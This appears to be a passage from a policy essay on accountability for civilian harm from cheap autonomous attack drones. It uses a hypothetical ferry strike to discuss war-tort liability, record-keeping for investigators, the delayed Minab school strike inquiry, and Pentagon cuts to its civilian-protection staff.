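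This would suit the ferry case better than a criminal trial, and it would also give the state a financial reason to reduce errors. The 200 drones cost $7 million, at $35,000 each. If the state owed $500,000 for each death, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would owe $9.5 million for the ferry deaths, more than it spent on all the drones.

A rich government might pay and carry on, which is why Crootof wants war torts to complement criminal law, not replace it. Proving whose drone caused the harm could also be difficult, since the American LUCAS is a copy of the Iranian Shahed. The largest obstacle is that states are unlikely to accept liability for their wars when they have been reluctant to accept it even for pollution. Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage across borders, but few have entered into force.

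### What changes when drones are cheap and numerous

A pattern of errors can be hard to see when many commanders each launch many drones. Suppose each drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a civilian vessel. A commander who launches 200 has a 2 per cent chance of hitting one, and may reasonably think the risk acceptable. If 50 commanders do the same, they will hit one on average. The commander whose drone hit the vessel puts it down to bad luck, and the other 49 see nothing wrong in their own records. Only someone who compares the records of all 50 launches, and of the next 50, can find out that the software repeatedly misidentifies the same kind of radar.

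When a commander approves attacks as a group, nobody selects the individual targets, so nobody can explain each choice either. If an officer had selected the ferry, investigators could ask why. The commander can explain why the launch as a whole was worthwhile, but the only explanation for attacking the ferry is a label and a score that were lost with the drone.

Planned losses make errors easier to overlook. The commander might expect the enemy to shoot down or jam 120 of the 200 drones and another 20 to break down. If 25 are unaccounted for afterwards, nobody will search the sea for the extra five, worth $175,000 in total, even though one of them hit the ferry. A search for a missing crewed aircraft would start the same day.

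A commander can properly accept the loss of 140 drones, because the state owns them and nobody is aboard. Accepting harm to civilians is a different decision, even if a planner lists both under "failures" in the same table. The ferry passengers did not agree to the risk. The rule of proportionality does not excuse the attack either, because the drone attacked the ferry as its target rather than hitting it while attacking something nearby. An error rate from a test report can help a commander judge the danger, but it does not entitle the commander to a certain number of wrong attacks. Planners could separate the two decisions by estimating wrong attacks separately from lost equipment and requiring the commander to sign for that estimate by itself.

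### The records an investigator needs

| Record | What it would reveal | Where it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Mission limits | Whether the ferry was inside the approved area and time | Headquarters |
| Approvals | Who accepted which risk, and on what information | Headquarters |
| Software version | Whether testers had examined this version | Headquarters, if the crew recorded it at launch |
| Link status | When contact ended and whether anyone sent a recall order | The control station |
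| Sensor data | What the drone detected and how its software labelled it | Only on the drone, unless it sent the data first |

Four of the five records can survive the loss of the drone, so a force that cannot produce them has failed to keep them. The control station's log can show that someone sent a recall order, but not whether the drone received it.

Sensor data are harder to save. A short message with the time, position, label and score might take up 200 bytes, and a compressed picture 100 kilobytes. Over a poor link carrying 10 kilobits a second, the message would take less than a fifth of a second to send and the picture 80 seconds, during which a drone as fast as a Shahed flies about four kilometres. A drone could send the message in a brief gap in the jamming, but probably not the picture. A commander may also forbid transmissions until the last moments to keep the drone hidden.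 If no data arrive, investigators can still run the same software on recordings of similar ferry radars. If it repeats the mistake, they have a likely cause and can warn other units.

Current American policy covers this only in part. According to the Congressional Research Service, Directive 3000.09 requires auditable data and makes the people who use autonomous weapons responsible for doing so "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. These standards govern conduct and design but do not list the records that every launch must leave behind. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would require autonomous weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. For a one-way drone, that requirement would need to specify that a copy of the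 records be stored elsewhere before the drone explodes.

### The Minab inquiry

The investigation of the February 28, 2026 strike on the girls' school in Minab shows that an inquiry can stall even when the technical questions are fairly simple. A preliminary inquiry found that officers at US Central Command had produced the missile's coordinates from outdated intelligence, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* (2026). An investigator can trace a set of coordinates to a database entry and ask who last checked it, but no such entry would exist for the ferry.

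Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions at Minab because it used outdated intelligence. If so, the United States broke the law of war and may owe compensation, even if no officer acted recklessly enough to commit a war crime.

The Pentagon sensibly gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, which would otherwise have been investigating itself. But lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command held on to it, according to a CNN report carried by the American television station KEYT. In July, several members of the U.S. Senate (2026) demanded the complete, unredacted investigation and put the reported death toll at 175 or more, including about 120 children. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report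 that the document had been almost finished for months, but that Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after the November 3 elections at the earliest.

By then seven and a half months had passed since the Minab strike. The Pentagon had published a redacted report on the Kunduz hospital strike less than seven months after that attack. Investigators had apparently established the main facts about Minab by March, so better data from the weapon would not have shortened the delay.

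### The offices that handle civilian harm

Most mistaken strikes get much less attention than Minab. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), American forces had used 13,629 munitions against Iran when Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, had recorded hundreds of incidents. Some of those may have been Israeli strikes or false reports, but Cooper said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

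A 2022 Pentagon plan set out 133 actions for preventing, investigating and responding to civilian harm. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that officials had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025, but had not fully completed any by that September. Slow hiring and weak guidance had delayed the plan from the start. Then officials proposed major changes, staff left, and the department stopped funding a shared database of civilian harm that was due to start operating in October 2025. The database could have helped someone notice the same error across 50 separate launches.

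Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that the program's staff fell from a little under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had asked to keep all 16 of its posts and said it needed at least nine, but it had one person left when the war with Iran began. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains troops and studies past strikes, went from 40 people to nine. Officials told The Intercept that those who remain may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

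Hegseth saw the programme as an obstacle to "maximum lethality", and the Army's acting secretary called it redundant. The whole effort had cost about $80 million a year, the price of two medium USVs. The commanders Hegseth consulted disagreed. Nine chose the mildest of the three cuts he offered, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification", which is a military objection as much as a humanitarian one, because a missile that hits a school by mistake leaves the intended target intact.

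The inspector general warned that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* treats the finding as proof of a violation. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law, though in April he had proposed reviving the programme with 70 full-time staff to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. At the end of August the Pentagon was still exploring a partial restoration, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection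 group it had helped to found.

Software may make up for some of the missing staff. The center has developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time to assess the civilian surroundings of an operation by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. The assistant could help planners find a ferry route before a launch. It helps much less with the work afterwards, such as interviewing survivors, comparing their accounts with strike records and deciding whether to pay.

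Outside reports matter more when the weapon leaves no data. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, not counting its strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths from American strikes in Yemen alone that year. When Airwars tried to send US Southern Command evidence of casualties in Venezuela, the command had no way to receive it, and the Pentagon redirected the group to the nine people at the center. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) says the retreat has left victims without access to repair and amends. The families of the ferry passengers would need an office that could accept their account, match it to one drone out of 200 and authorise a payment.
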